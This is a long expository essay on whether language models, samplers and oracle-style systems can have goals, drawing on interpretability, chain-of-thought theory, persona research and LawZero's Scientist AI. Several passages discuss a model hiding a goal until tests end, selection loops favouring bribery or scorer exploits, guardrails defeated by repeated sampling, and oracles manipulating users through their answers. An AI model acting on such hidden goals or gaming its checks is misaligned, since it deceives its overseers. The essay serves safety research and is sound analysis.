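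Language models also plan a little. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found features (patterns of activity associated with a concept) for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model wrote any of the second line. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a line leading to "habit" instead. When they injected a new word into 25 other poems, the model ended its line with that word in 70% of cases.

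Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half the poems they investigated. They study a simplified replacement for the model, and they say this method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try.

Later studies suggest that planning of this kind is less common in other models. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set a stricter standard, under which an internal representation must cause both a later word and earlier words that prepare for it. Reading a future word from the activations isn't enough, since a probe could predict the later terms of 0, 2, 4, 6 in a model that doesn't plan. They asked five Qwen-3 models to complete sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is correct because "accountant" follows. Only the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, chose "an" in more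 than 80% of the cases that required it, and suppressing features such as "accountant" made the correct choice less likely. In rhyming couplets, even the larger models seldom planned far ahead.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They could read information about the coming rhyme at the line break in all three, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on it. *What's the Plan?* reports a more positive result: adding a signal to the activations can change the rhyme in many models. But this may only show that the models can use such a signal, not that they normally produce and use one themselves.

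### Representing a goal and having one

These experiments show that a pass can contain computation about later steps and that the output can depend on it. Such computation still falls short of preferring an outcome in the world. Claude's "rabbit" features affect a word in the next line it writes. Leela analyses a position the same way whether it comes from a live game or a puzzle book.

Accurate prediction may also require computing what someone else is trying to do. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) describes Maia, a chess network that learned from 12 million human games to predict the moves of people at different skill levels. Representing a beginner's aim of winning a queen might help the network predict that the beginner will capture it and overlook a checkmate, but the aim would still be the beginner's.

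We could tell the difference by changing the player's aim. Suppose a network also receives a note about each player, and one note describes a player who is trying to lose. If the network only represents players' goals, it will give high probabilities to losing moves. If it has its own goal of getting the player to win, it will still favour winning moves, and its predictions will be wrong.

Without such a test, the two are hard to tell apart, because a network that predicts very strong players and a network that aims to win will usually favour the same moves. Hubinger and colleagues warn of a related confusion in what they call deceptive alignment, where a mesa-optimizer might represent the training objective and score well on it only as a means to some other objective of its own.

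### Winning without a memory

A feed-forward network retains nothing from one pass to the next unless other software feeds information back in. It can still pursue something that takes more than one pass. In chess, for example, such a network can pursue a win over many moves even if it starts afresh on each one.

Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search, to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in positions from 10 million human games. They trained transformers on about 15 billion of these estimates. The largest had 270 million parameters and reached a blitz rating of 2895 against humans on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that this may be because humans, unlike programs, resign in lost positions, because the two groups' ratings aren't comparable,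 or because programs punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely.

The transformer takes as input only the current position and one candidate move, and it outputs a distribution over the chance of winning. It runs a separate forward pass for every legal move, and ordinary code then picks the move with the highest expected value. The goal of winning therefore belongs to the network and the code together. If the code picked the move with the lowest value instead, the network would give the same estimates, but the program would play to lose.

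Other networks output a distribution over moves directly. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a newer Leela network that won all five games against a human rated above 2100, using one pass per move and no search. If we count the network's most probable move as its output, its weights pass the working test for winning at chess, because the network finds another attack when the opponent blocks the first.

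The network doesn't need a record of its earlier moves, because the board already contains their effects. Suppose a hundred computers each hold a copy of the weights, and each plays one move and is then switched off. If the copies always choose the most probable move, they play the same game a single computer would have played.

This works only while the input shows how far the game has progressed. Chess players can claim a draw when the same position occurs three times, but the network of Ruoss and colleagues can't detect that such a draw is near because its input doesn't include earlier positions. The network also sometimes fails to finish a game that is completely won. A move that leads to checkmate in three and another that leads to checkmate in five may both get the top score, and the program can switch between winning plans until it draws or even loses. Ruoss and colleagues corrected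 both problems outside the network, by adding a check for repeated positions and by using Stockfish when several moves scored above 99%.

Text can carry state, as a chessboard does. When Claude writes the second line of its couplet, each pass can recompute the activations at the line break, including those for "rabbit", from the text so far. Software usually stores these values to save time, but the plan doesn't depend on storing them.

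A file of weights can have a goal while it isn't running, in the same sense that a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. The goal is a disposition that consists in what the network would output across many inputs, so a single forward pass may reveal very little of it. In chess, one knight sacrifice could come from a network that aims to win or from one that gives its knights away whenever it can.

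The same is true of a clinic model whose scores are too high or too low depending on which would get the clinic funded. Suppose we somehow knew the correct probability for 40 versions of the plan, and each of the model's estimates was wrong by two percentage points in the direction that helped the clinic. No single error would stand out, but if the directions were as random as coin tosses, the chance that all 40 would favour the clinic would be about one in a trillion.

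## A model sampled many times

A sampler can be a few lines of code, and it doesn't change the weights. But the model and the sampler together can do much that a single pass can't, and some of it looks like pursuing a goal.

### Text as memory

A transformer probably can't track five cups through an arbitrarily long series of swaps in one pass, but it can with a sampler. The model writes down the cups' order after the first swap, reads it back together with the second swap, writes down the new order, and continues through the remaining swaps. Each pass handles one swap, and the text stores the order between passes.

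Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how writing tokens before answering expands the set of problems a transformer can solve. They let the transformer write t(n) tokens on an input of length n.

The answer depends on how fast t(n) grows. If it grows only as the logarithm of n (about 20 tokens for an input of a million), the transformer gains little, and Merrill and Sabharwal know of no concrete problem that such a short chain would help with. If it grows in proportion to n, the transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads. The five cups are such a machine, with their 120 possible orders as its states. If t(n) can grow as any fixed power of n, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, the class that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.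 In the proof, the transformer carries out one step of a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, for each token it writes.

These results show that suitable weights exist, not that training would find them. The proofs also assume an idealised form of attention, the operation that combines information from different positions in the text. Merrill and Sabharwal note that a polynomial number of passes through a large model would probably be impractical. Other theorists have used different assumptions. *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026) describes a result by Li and colleagues, who limited numerical precision as well as the number of layers and found that a chain of thought still lets a transformer solve inherently serial problems. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) studies softmax attention, the kind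 that working models normally use.

Tracking cups doesn't involve preferring any outcome, and extra steps don't create a preference. But they do weaken one reason for doubting that a model can plan, because a sampler can write a twenty-step plan for opening the clinic, find that step 9 is impossible, and go back to change step 3. If something else in the system supplies a goal, memory lets the system work on it for much longer.

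LawZero's researchers restrict memory for this reason. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, an earlier description of the Scientist AI, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) require identical answers to identical queries, because nothing carries over from one query to the next. They say that someone could turn the system into an agent by feeding its outputs and new observations back into its next query. They also warn that a hidden agent might try to reconstruct its situation from clues in the query.

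This restriction applies between queries. Within a single query, the Explainer can propose a series of intermediate statements for the Predictor to evaluate, and Bengio and colleagues compare this series to a chain of thought in the safety case. So even if the Predictor has no memory, the system can still do a good deal of serial reasoning within one answer.

### Characters in sampled text

People write with purposes and about people who have purposes. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that a model sampling words according to the statistics of human language will often behave like an agent simply by imitating agents.

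Suppose we give a language model the opening of a diary by a health director who is determined to open a clinic by June, and sample a continuation. If we insert an entry in which her builder goes bankrupt, she will probably phone another builder in the next one. If we insert an entry in which the council objects, she will probably start lobbying. The text keeps returning to the same outcome as circumstances change, as the working test requires. But the same weights would just as readily continue the diary of someone campaigning against the clinic.

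One influential description distinguishes a simulator from the characters it produces. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, credit the idea to a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus. They define the simulator as a base model (a language model before any further training) plus a sampler that feeds the model's output back into it, and perhaps a user interface. The characters, or simulacra, exist only while the simulator runs. A simulacrum can appear to have goals, but Shanahan and colleagues hold that the simulator has none, "not even simulated versions".

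They also argue that the simulator doesn't commit to one character in advance. For example, in a game of twenty questions, a chatbot that says it has thought of an object hasn't necessarily picked one. If the user gives up, asks for the answer and then regenerates it, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its earlier replies. At each point, the text so far is consistent with many objects, and the next token rules some of them out.

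The health director's goal can be just as unsettled. In one continuation of her diary, she might secretly hope the clinic will fail, while in another she mortgages her house to pay for it. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could settle on an object by recording it in a hidden monologue. Similarly, once the diary states what the director wants, each later pass takes that statement as input and tends to produce text that fits it. The memory a sampler provides can therefore make a character's goal more stable.

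Whether the simulator has the director's goal depends on whether we count the prompt as part of it. If we do, the combined system keeps steering the text toward an open clinic. Shanahan and colleagues leave the prompt out, which makes it one of the circumstances, and the outcome changes when the prompt does. Their claim is plausible for the system defined that way. They add that once role-play can affect the world, through a user or tools such as email, the difference between playing an agent and being one starts to look "a little moot".

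They also reject the idea that the simulator plays its characters to further its own agenda. They offer this as a way of understanding base models and don't report a test of it. One could test it by having the model continue thousands of stories, some about people who want the clinic and some about people who oppose it. If the clinic opened more often than in human stories with the same beginnings, whichever side the main character was on, that would be evidence of a goal that belonged to no character. The comparison with human stories matters because main characters usually get what they want.

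### When training picks the character

The public rarely uses base models. Developers train them further on examples of good answers and on ratings of their outputs, which may change where a character's goal comes from. In *Janus' Simulators*, the blogger Scott Alexander raises the objection that if developers punish a model for simulating bad characters, it will simulate good ones, and in the end it "only ever simulates one character", the helpful, harmless and honest assistant. Training has built that character into the weights, so it no longer needs a prompt to introduce it.

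Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, develop this into a hypothesis about AI assistants. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. Their evidence comes from models' behaviour, their internal workings, and how training on one task generalises to others. The hypothesis might explain why assistants sometimes describe themselves as human. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* gives the example of Claude telling employees that it would deliver snacks in person, dressed in a navy blazer and a red tie. A developer is unlikely to have trained for that on purpose, but it is a natural thing for a character drawn from human writing to say.

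The hypothesis also offers an explanation of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of harmful data, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly on unrelated prompts. Under the hypothesis, as the technology glossary Envisioning explains it, the training makes the model switch characters, because someone who writes insecure code for an unsuspecting user is more likely to be a malicious character than a helpful assistant. This would explain why the bad behavior spreads so widely. But the training might instead strengthen a general tendency to give harmful answers, without involving anything like a character, and that would explain the spread too. Envisioning reports that the hypothesis's proponents regard it as unsettled and don't know whether it will still apply as developers do more training after pretraining.

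Whatever the mechanism, Shanahan and colleagues' claims about base models don't automatically apply to assistants. In the diary, the goal of opening the clinic comes from the prompt and is absent without it. If an assistant steers toward the same outcome under thousands of prompts that never mention it, the prompt can't be the source. The weights and the sampler then pass the working test even when the system boundary excludes the prompt.

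LawZero plans to avoid learning characters in this way. Its researchers would label each piece of text as something a particular source said, so that the Predictor treats an expression of desire as a fact to be explained. They also don't intend to start from an existing language model. Yet Bengio and colleagues argue that this loses none of the information needed to predict text. Given any opening, one can query the Predictor for the probability of each possible next token. A sampler could draw a token from these probabilities, add it to the opening and query the Predictor again. In principle, a sampler could use the Predictor to write the health director's diary, although Bengio and colleagues present this as a requirement for future implementations and haven't demonstrated it.

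### Asking what success would look like

A sampler can also acquire a goal without any character. Suppose a model has learned how people in the region try to open clinics. In 90% of cases they follow plan A, applying to a national fund, which works 1% of the time. In 9% they follow plan B, leasing an empty surgery, which works 20% of the time. In the remaining 1% they follow plan C, bribing the planning officer, which works 90% of the time.

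Suppose we learn that a clinic opened and ask which plan its founders followed. Out of 1,000 attempts to open a clinic, 900 follow plan A and 9 of those succeed, 90 follow plan B and 18 succeed, and 10 follow plan C and 9 succeed. Of the 36 successes, a quarter used plan A, half used plan B and a quarter used plan C. Statisticians call this conditioning on success, and it correctly answers this question about the past.

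But a sampler can use the same calculation to choose what to do. It might sample plans with simulated outcomes, discard those that fail, and recommend one of the rest. Or it might give a language model the heading "How we opened our clinic on time" and let the model continue the text. This is called planning as inference because the system assumes it has reached its goal and infers the actions that led there.

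If we take the new probabilities as the starting point and condition on success again, they shift further.

| | Initially | Conditioned once | Conditioned twice | Conditioned five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (works 1% of the time) | 0.90 | 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.000 |
| Plan B (works 20% of the time) | 0.09 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.005 |
| Plan C (works 90% of the time) | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.995 |
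| Chance that a plan drawn this way works | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.90 |

After k rounds, each plan's probability is proportional to its initial probability multiplied by the kth power of its chance of success. The initial probabilities, which reflect what people normally do, matter less as k grows, and in the limit the sampler always picks the plan most likely to work.

The second round no longer answers the original question. It would be right if the same plan had succeeded in two independent attempts, but there was only one success, and the calculation counts it twice. This could easily happen by accident. Developers might train the model on successful samples and then ask the new model for plans that succeed. The first round would then be part of the weights, and a model that once described common practice would already be biased toward plans that succeed.

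Reinforcement learning can produce the same pattern. Suppose developers reward a model with the logarithm of each plan's chance of success and penalise it for departing from its original probabilities. The best policy is then the same as the result of conditioning once if the penalty has a weight of 1, or ten times if the weight is 0.1.

Conditioning once is a weak way to plan. A plan drawn from the conditioned distribution works only 33% of the time, because many of the successes that used plan A were lucky. Still, the sampler passes the working test. If the planning officer retires and bribery, plan C, works only 1% of the time, conditioning on success moves nearly all of plan C's share to the other plans, and the recommended plan is still about five times as likely to work as a typical one.

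The example also shows why LawZero's researchers are wary of asking even a pure predictor for plans. People rarely bribe planning officers, so a model that describes common practice rarely suggests bribery. Conditioning on success makes that suggestion 25 times as likely, although nobody has asked for a bribe or trained the model to favour one. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximisation, and that a goal that is hard to achieve within safety rules could lead the system to loopholes in those rules.

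### Keeping the best of many

Best-of-n sampling is simpler. The sampler draws n outputs, a scorer rates each one, and the sampler keeps the highest-rated one, as with the fifty drafts of the clinic plan.

Selecting the highest-scoring of many drafts can make a rare property common, even though the model that writes them stays the same. Suppose 1% of drafts include a bribe and the scorer always rates those drafts above the rest. The chance that at least one of n drafts includes a bribe is 1 − 0.99^n, so the chosen draft includes one about 10% of the time when n is 10, just under 40% when n is 50, and 63% when n is 100.

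Researchers often measure how far selection has moved a distribution with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over outputs drawn from the new distribution. For best-of-n, a well-known formula gives a divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n. If all possible outputs are ranked by score on a scale from 0 to 1, the rank v of a random output is uniform and the highest of n ranks has density nvⁿ⁻¹. Averaging log(nvⁿ⁻¹) under that density gives the formula. For n = 100, it gives about 3.6.

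*Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) corrected this by proving that the formula is only an upper bound. The derivation assumes that no two drafts share a rank, but a language model can produce the same output twice. If the model has only two possible outputs, with probabilities of 99% and 1%, and the scorer ranks the rare one higher, the true divergence for n = 100 is about 2.3. If the model always gives the same answer, the divergence is zero for every n, because selection can't change the output.

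These figures are somewhat reassuring. Drawing n samples can't make any output more than n times as likely, so an output with a probability of one in a billion stays below one in ten million when n is 100. A goal that depended on finding one extremely rare text would need far more samples, or a generator that had already learned to produce such texts. But a small divergence doesn't guarantee safety. In the two-output case, the probability of the rare output rises from 1% to 63% with a divergence of only 2.3.

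### The condition, the scorer or the loop

To investigate which part of a best-of-n system has the goal, we can change each part separately. If we reverse the scorer so that it gives its highest scores to plans that will fail, the system picks bad plans, even though the generator and the loop are unchanged. If we keep the scorer and set n to 1, the system follows common practice again. If the generator always writes the same plan, the scorer and the loop can't change which plan the system picks.

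The system resembles a thermostat, whose sensor, switch and heater hold a room at 20 degrees only in combination. The generator supplies the alternatives, the scorer sets the direction, and the loop applies it. A scorer that only returns accurate estimates has no more of a goal than the sensor, so the claim that it has no goals could be true even if the system that uses it reliably steers toward high scores. In planning as inference, the condition sets the direction, and it may be only a heading in a prompt.

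The comparison with a thermostat also helps identify the goal. A thermostat controls the temperature at its sensor rather than in the room. Similarly, best-of-n selects for a high score, which a draft may get without leading to an open clinic. If 1% of drafts contain a phrase that causes the scorer to produce a mistakenly high estimate, selection favours those drafts just as it would favour a brilliant plan.

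A check that only accepts or rejects outputs can have this effect too. Suppose a guardrail correctly rejects 95% of a generator's proposals as harmful, correctly passes 4% as safe, and wrongly passes 1% that are harmful but look safe. If the sampler keeps drawing until a proposal passes, a fifth of the accepted proposals are harmful, even though the guardrail judges 99% of all proposals correctly. This happens because the sampler conditions on the guardrail's approval rather than on safety.

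How to remove the goal depends on which part sets the direction. An engineer can delete a scoring rule from ordinary code or change a heading in a prompt in a few minutes. But if developers have trained the model on the selected outputs, the preference is in the weights, and removing the loop won't remove it.

### Averaging over hypotheses or choosing among them

A system can draw many samples without selecting among them. In Bayesian inference, a system weights many hypotheses by how plausible each was beforehand and how well it explains the data, then averages their predictions. Suppose two hypotheses about the soil under the clinic are equally probable. Under one, building there has a 0.8 probability of harming residents, and under the other, 0.02. The average is 0.41. A system that picked a single hypothesis would report 0.8 or 0.02 and would be badly overconfident either way.

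Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that this is a safety advantage. Ordinary training allows a network to settle on one of several hypotheses that fit the data equally well, while Bayesian training pushes it to cover them all. They compare this to the difference between maximising a reward, which can produce any one policy that does well, and matching a reward, where the aim is to find all the policies that do well. Fornasiere and colleagues add that when two theories fit the data equally, the Scientist AI would average over them and would have no drive to run an experiment to decide between them.

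Averaging and best-of-n respond differently to more samples. The hypotheses about the soil and their weights fix the expected average at 0.41. The average of 100 random draws will usually be within about 0.04 of that number, and more draws bring it closer. Best-of-n selects increasingly rare outputs as n grows, as long as there are higher-scoring outputs left to find.

LawZero's Explainer complicates this because it is a learned model that chooses which intermediate statements the Predictor averages over. If the Predictor's probabilities are perfectly consistent with one another, the choice makes no difference. For example, the Explainer might propose "the soil is contaminated", which the Predictor considers 50% likely, with an 80% chance of harm if it is true and a 2% chance if it is false. Or it might propose "the builder is experienced", which the Predictor considers 60% likely, with a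 30% chance of harm if it is true and a 57.5% chance if it is false. The average chance of harm is 41% in both cases.

Real networks are not perfectly consistent. A Predictor given information only about the builder might fail to account for the soil and estimate 0.15. An Explainer that had learned which statements lead to low estimates could then lower the estimate without saying anything false. The size of this effect depends on how inconsistent the Predictor is. Bengio and colleagues respond that training penalises such inconsistencies. They also require the Explainer to include the question of whether a claim is true whenever a query involves someone's claim, which removes one opportunity for omission.

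Designers can shift a learned generator from averaging over hypotheses toward selecting one by making it favour high-scoring hypotheses more strongly. LawZero's researchers have proposed training generators with GFlowNets, a method that teaches a network to sample items with probability proportional to a score. Bengio and colleagues mention in the 2025 paper that changing the temperature setting can turn a GFlowNet into an approximate optimiser. The arithmetic is the same as for repeated conditioning. Suppose three hypotheses have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the third predicts harm. Averaging gives a 20% risk. If the temperature setting raises each probability to the tenth power before rescaling, the first hypothesis gets more than 99% of the weight and the estimated risk falls to about 0.01%.

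That generator would be dangerously overconfident, but it wouldn't yet have a goal in the world, because it favours the likeliest hypothesis whether or not doing so gets the clinic built. A generator can also miss a hypothesis that never came up in training, which distorts the average without favouring any outcome. Selection amounts to pursuing an outcome only if the score depends on that outcome or on something that reliably goes with it.

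The score could come to do so in ways that look harmless. Bengio and colleagues suggested in 2025 that the generator could look for short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer. Such a score rewards informative statements, like the one about contaminated soil, and should not change a consistent estimator's average. If developers instead rewarded explanations that users found convincing, or that led to approval of more projects, the generator would learn to produce explanations that had those effects.

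Bengio and colleagues also described a generator that proposes experiments, so its outputs are actions. It would be more likely to sample an experiment the more the result is expected to reveal about competing theories. This is a soft form of selection for an outcome, namely that the researchers learn something. Bengio and colleagues recognised that such a system might tamper with its sources of information, and they proposed excluding tampering from the options and having a guardrail check the experiments.

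Fornasiere and colleagues defend a freer generator by comparing it to an untrusted prover whose arguments a trusted verifier checks. Computer scientists have shown that a limited verifier can benefit from an untrusted prover's advice. But in a footnote, Fornasiere and colleagues name actor-critic systems as an earlier use of similar ideas, and those systems steer toward reward even when neither part does so alone. How developers train the generator therefore matters a lot. If its score rises whenever the estimator gives a low risk of harm, it will learn to produce whatever gets a low estimate, including outputs whose risk the estimator underestimates.

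## Why a system without actuators can still have goals

A model and its sampler produce only numbers and text, but that doesn't show that they have no goals. Fornasiere and colleagues at LawZero treat being able to act and having goals as separate properties. They describe three pillars of agency, each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions available to a system. A scale can only display weights, for instance, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes to others and to favour behaviour that leads to them. Intelligence is the ability to acquire and use knowledge, which includes memory and reasoning. A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three.

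Fornasiere and colleagues argue that removing any one of the three pillars (intelligence, affordances and goal-directedness) substantially reduces the risk. An intelligent system with goals but no affordances can't affect the world, and one with many affordances but no goals has no reason to use them in any particular direction. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues made the stronger claim that eliminating any one pillar would be enough to mitigate most kinds of loss-of-control risk. They want to keep intelligence but still plan to restrict both affordances and goal-directedness, because agency comes in degrees and safety engineering needs redundancy.

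Removing a system's affordances reduces risk by limiting what it can bring about, but doesn't determine what it would pursue if someone connected it to actuators. Removing its goals reduces risk by leaving it nothing to pursue, even if it is connected. A disconnected system can therefore be non-agentic in LawZero's sense and still have a goal.

### A goal with no way to act on it

Suppose a prisoner intends to find the man who informed on him, but his cell stays locked for ten years and he does nothing toward that goal. We would still say he had the goal all along, because he would have gone looking for the man if a guard had left the door open. Bengio and colleagues mention a more extreme case, a person with locked-in syndrome, who they say has zero affordances regardless of intelligence. We would not conclude that such a patient has stopped wanting to see their children.

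A goal in the working sense is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass, and something has to underlie it. The prisoner's brain underlies his goals, and a neural network's weights would underlie its goals. Bengio and colleagues argue that goal-directedness requires a persistent state to keep track of what the system values. Fixed weights could serve as that state, and disconnecting the network doesn't change them.

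The prisoner example shows only that a disconnected system may have a goal. We know about the prisoner's goal because he talks about it and had a life before prison, but a network that has never acted has no such history.

### One available action

Watching a disconnected system tells us very little about its goals. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) proposes a formal measure that makes this precise, called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). It measures how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming it pursues a certain outcome than by assuming it chooses at random.

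To calculate MEG, we first decide how much utility each outcome has. For every level of average utility the system could achieve, we take the most random way of behaving that achieves it, so that we assume as little as possible about the system. This gives a set of model behaviours, and we pick the one that best predicts what the system does. For a single decision with n available actions, the score is

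MEG = average of [log p(action) − log(1/n)],

where p(action) is the probability that the best model behaviour gives to the action the system takes. For several decisions, we add up the terms.

In the paper's example, a mouse can go left or right, and the cheese is equally likely to be on either side. Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best model behaviour does the same, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Random guessing gets log ½ = −0.69, so the MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score with two actions.

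If the mouse is in a narrow tube that leads only to the right, it has one available action. Every model behaviour gives that action a probability of 1, so the MEG is log 1 − log 1 = 0. The calculation doesn't depend on anything about the mouse, so a hungry mouse, a mouse that hates cheese and a clockwork mouse all score zero. MacDermott and colleagues also prove that MEG can't exceed the sum of log n over all decisions, where n is the number of actions available at each decision, and this bound gives the same result.

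The bound also applies to systems with little choice. A system that answers one yes-or-no question can score at most 0.69, while one that answers a thousand can score up to 693. MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one, and a larger problem leaves room for more evidence. They saw a related effect in a small grid world where an agent had to reach a target while avoiding a cliff. Enlarging the target from one square to four lowered the optimal policy's score for reaching it, because more policies would have done well anyway, just as every policy in the tube leads to the same place.

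So a score of zero in the tube means we have no evidence of goal-directedness. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of such evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. They were thinking of a tester who measures the wrong variables, but the warning applies equally to a tester who leaves the system nothing to choose.

### Reconnecting the system

Opening the tube separates some of the mice. The hungry mouse now scores 0.69, and a clockwork mouse that turns at random scores zero. The mouse that hates cheese also scores 0.69, because MEG treats reliably avoiding an outcome as just as goal-directed as reliably achieving it. (MacDermott and colleagues note that one could give such cases a negative sign.)

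We can do something similar with the clinic model. Suppose two versions both return 0.55 for a plan when nothing depends on their scores. An engineer then connects each version to a program that funds any plan scoring above 0.6, and describes this rule in the input. The first version still returns 0.55, but the second returns 0.62. The second version returns 0.72 when the engineer raises the threshold to 0.7, and 0.45 when the engineer changes the rule to fund only plans that score below 0.5. The second version has the goal of getting the clinic funded, and years of tests that never mentioned funding could have missed that goal.

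The connection can be simulated. A network's output depends on its input, so a simulated funding program will reveal the same behaviour as a real one if it produces the same inputs. Producing the same inputs is harder for a system that exchanges letters with builders, because the simulated replies may look different from real ones. A system with a hidden goal could behave well whenever it noticed the difference. Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers could fake a threat to an AI, such as its imminent replacement by a newer version, to get it to reveal a malicious goal. They advise doing this extremely carefully, in a sandbox (an isolated computing environment).

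A test like this also needs a comparison, because a new connection can add a goal as well as reveal one. The move-picking code added one to the chess transformer of Ruoss and colleagues. If a clinic model starts getting clinics opened after an engineer attaches it to a new program, the goal may have come from the program. To check, the engineer can attach the same program to a model known to give accurate estimates. If both systems push for clinics equally hard, the program is probably responsible. If only one does, the difference comes from the weights.

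### Powerful machinery without a goal

A machine can have powerful actuators and no goal. Suppose a dam has a sluice gate with eight positions, and a faulty controller picks one at random every hour. The gate could flood a town, but the controller's MEG is zero for every outcome, because no assumption about its goal would help us predict its next choice.

If engineers bolt the gate in place, its MEG is also zero, but the maximum possible score is different. Over a day, the controller of the working gate makes 24 choices among eight positions, so it could have scored up to 24 × log 8, or about 50. A score of zero out of 50 is good evidence that the controller isn't steering toward any outcome. The bolted gate can only score zero, so its score is no evidence about the controller. A tester who reports a low score should therefore also report the maximum.

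The random gate shows that a machine without goals can still be dangerous. But unlike a machine that is trying to flood the town, its controller won't look for another way to release the water if someone cuts the power. Fornasiere and colleagues use similar reasoning to argue that a randomly initialised network is a safe place to start training. A persistent goal in a complex world requires many coordinated choices, each adapted to circumstances, and such coordination is unlikely to arise by chance.

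### An answer is also an output

Few real systems have no actuators, because a system whose outputs reach nobody is useless. Even most people with locked-in syndrome can move their eyes, and the French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a memoir by blinking. Fornasiere and colleagues give a scale's ability to display weights as an example of an affordance. By that standard, displaying 0.62 on a committee's screen is also an affordance.

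In AI research, an oracle is a system that acts only by answering questions. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) analyses several ways to control an oracle and concludes that even this narrow design presents considerable challenges. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) argues that most oracles will be motivated to gain more control over the world by manipulating their users through the content of their answers. This follows from the paper's definition of an oracle as an agent that its designers have restricted to answering questions. The agent still has its goal under this restriction, but can pursue it only through its answers.

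Bengio and colleagues largely accept this. They write that an AI in a sandbox still has some affordances because it interacts with its operators, and that an oracle with any real-world goal would be concerning. Even a goal that sounds harmless, such as maximising the long-term accuracy of its predictions, could lead a system to make the world more predictable.

They nevertheless say that their design minimises affordances, using the word in another sense. They argue that the Scientist AI has no freedom in choosing its output because each question has only one correct probability. The tube physically prevents the mouse from turning left, but nothing prevents a network from returning 0.72 when the correct answer is 0.55. Only its training keeps it at 0.55. The restriction therefore holds only if the training worked, and whether training has given the network a goal is the question we are trying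 to answer.

Bengio and colleagues point out that even perfect training would leave some answers undetermined. The probability of A given B is the probability of both divided by the probability of B. If B is impossible, this is zero divided by zero, so any answer satisfies the training objective. A hidden agent could then pick whichever answer suited it. They propose ensuring that the questions are consistent.

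To measure an oracle's goals, a tester has to choose an outcome beyond the text it writes, such as what a reader does next. Any system that always gives the same output for the same input is maximally goal-directed toward its own outputs, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring a language model against its own text wouldn't be very insightful. They also prove that when intermediate events screen off a system's decisions from a later outcome, the system appears at least as goal-directed toward those events as toward the outcome. A tester who suspects a model of working toward a clinic's opening in June could therefore look for signs in the committee's vote in March, after accounting for anything else that links the score to the opening.

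### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Holden Karnofsky argued that people worried about AI had neglected a safer option than either agents or oracles. Karnofsky was then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, and the Singularity Institute was a charity concerned with the risks of advanced AI. His example of the safer option was Google Maps, and he drew the system boundary around the complete software package, including the display of the map.

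Google Maps scores several routes and displays the best one. Karnofsky called this kind of program a tool. In his description, it calculates which action would maximise some parameter, given a fixed set of data, and then summarises the calculation for the user. An agent does the same calculation but then carries out the action.

Karnofsky claimed that a tool has no goals, not just that it lacks actuators. He distinguished a tool, which has no motivations of any kind, from an oracle kept in a box, which still has a goal driving it. He wrote that a tool might misinterpret a question, but that there is no reason to expect it to trick anyone.

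The working test gives a mixed result for a route planner. If we ask for the way to the station and then close a road, the program displays another route there. With our request inside the boundary, it passes the test for the goal of finding routes that would get us to the station. But if we ignore the directions, the program doesn't switch to more persuasive wording, so it fails the test for the goal of getting people to follow its routes. An oracle that manipulates its users would pass both tests.

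The institute's side replied that Karnofsky's second step is harder than it looks. A route is easy to display, but the reasons for a plan that no human could have devised may fill an enormous search tree. To summarise them, the system has to choose among possible explanations, and a natural way to do that is to predict what each one would lead the user to believe. The system would then be selecting its outputs for their effects on a person. Suppose the clinic model picks the summary that will leave the committee with the most accurate beliefs. It might pick "This plan won't go ahead", because the committee would then drop the plan, making the belief correct.

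Another objection is that people will turn tools into agents, because a program that doesn't wait for human approval is faster and often more useful. Karnofsky had heard a version of this objection in which competitors build agents to gain power quickly. He replied that such programmers would be ignoring conventional wisdom about safety, and that the appropriate response was to stop them with security measures.

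The objection has proved a better forecast than Karnofsky's view that tools should be the default picture of advanced AI. By 2025, Bengio and colleagues were describing leading AI companies as focused on building systems that plan and act autonomously, with competitive pressure favouring the more agentic ones. The same weights can now run both a chatbot that drafts an email and a program that sends it.

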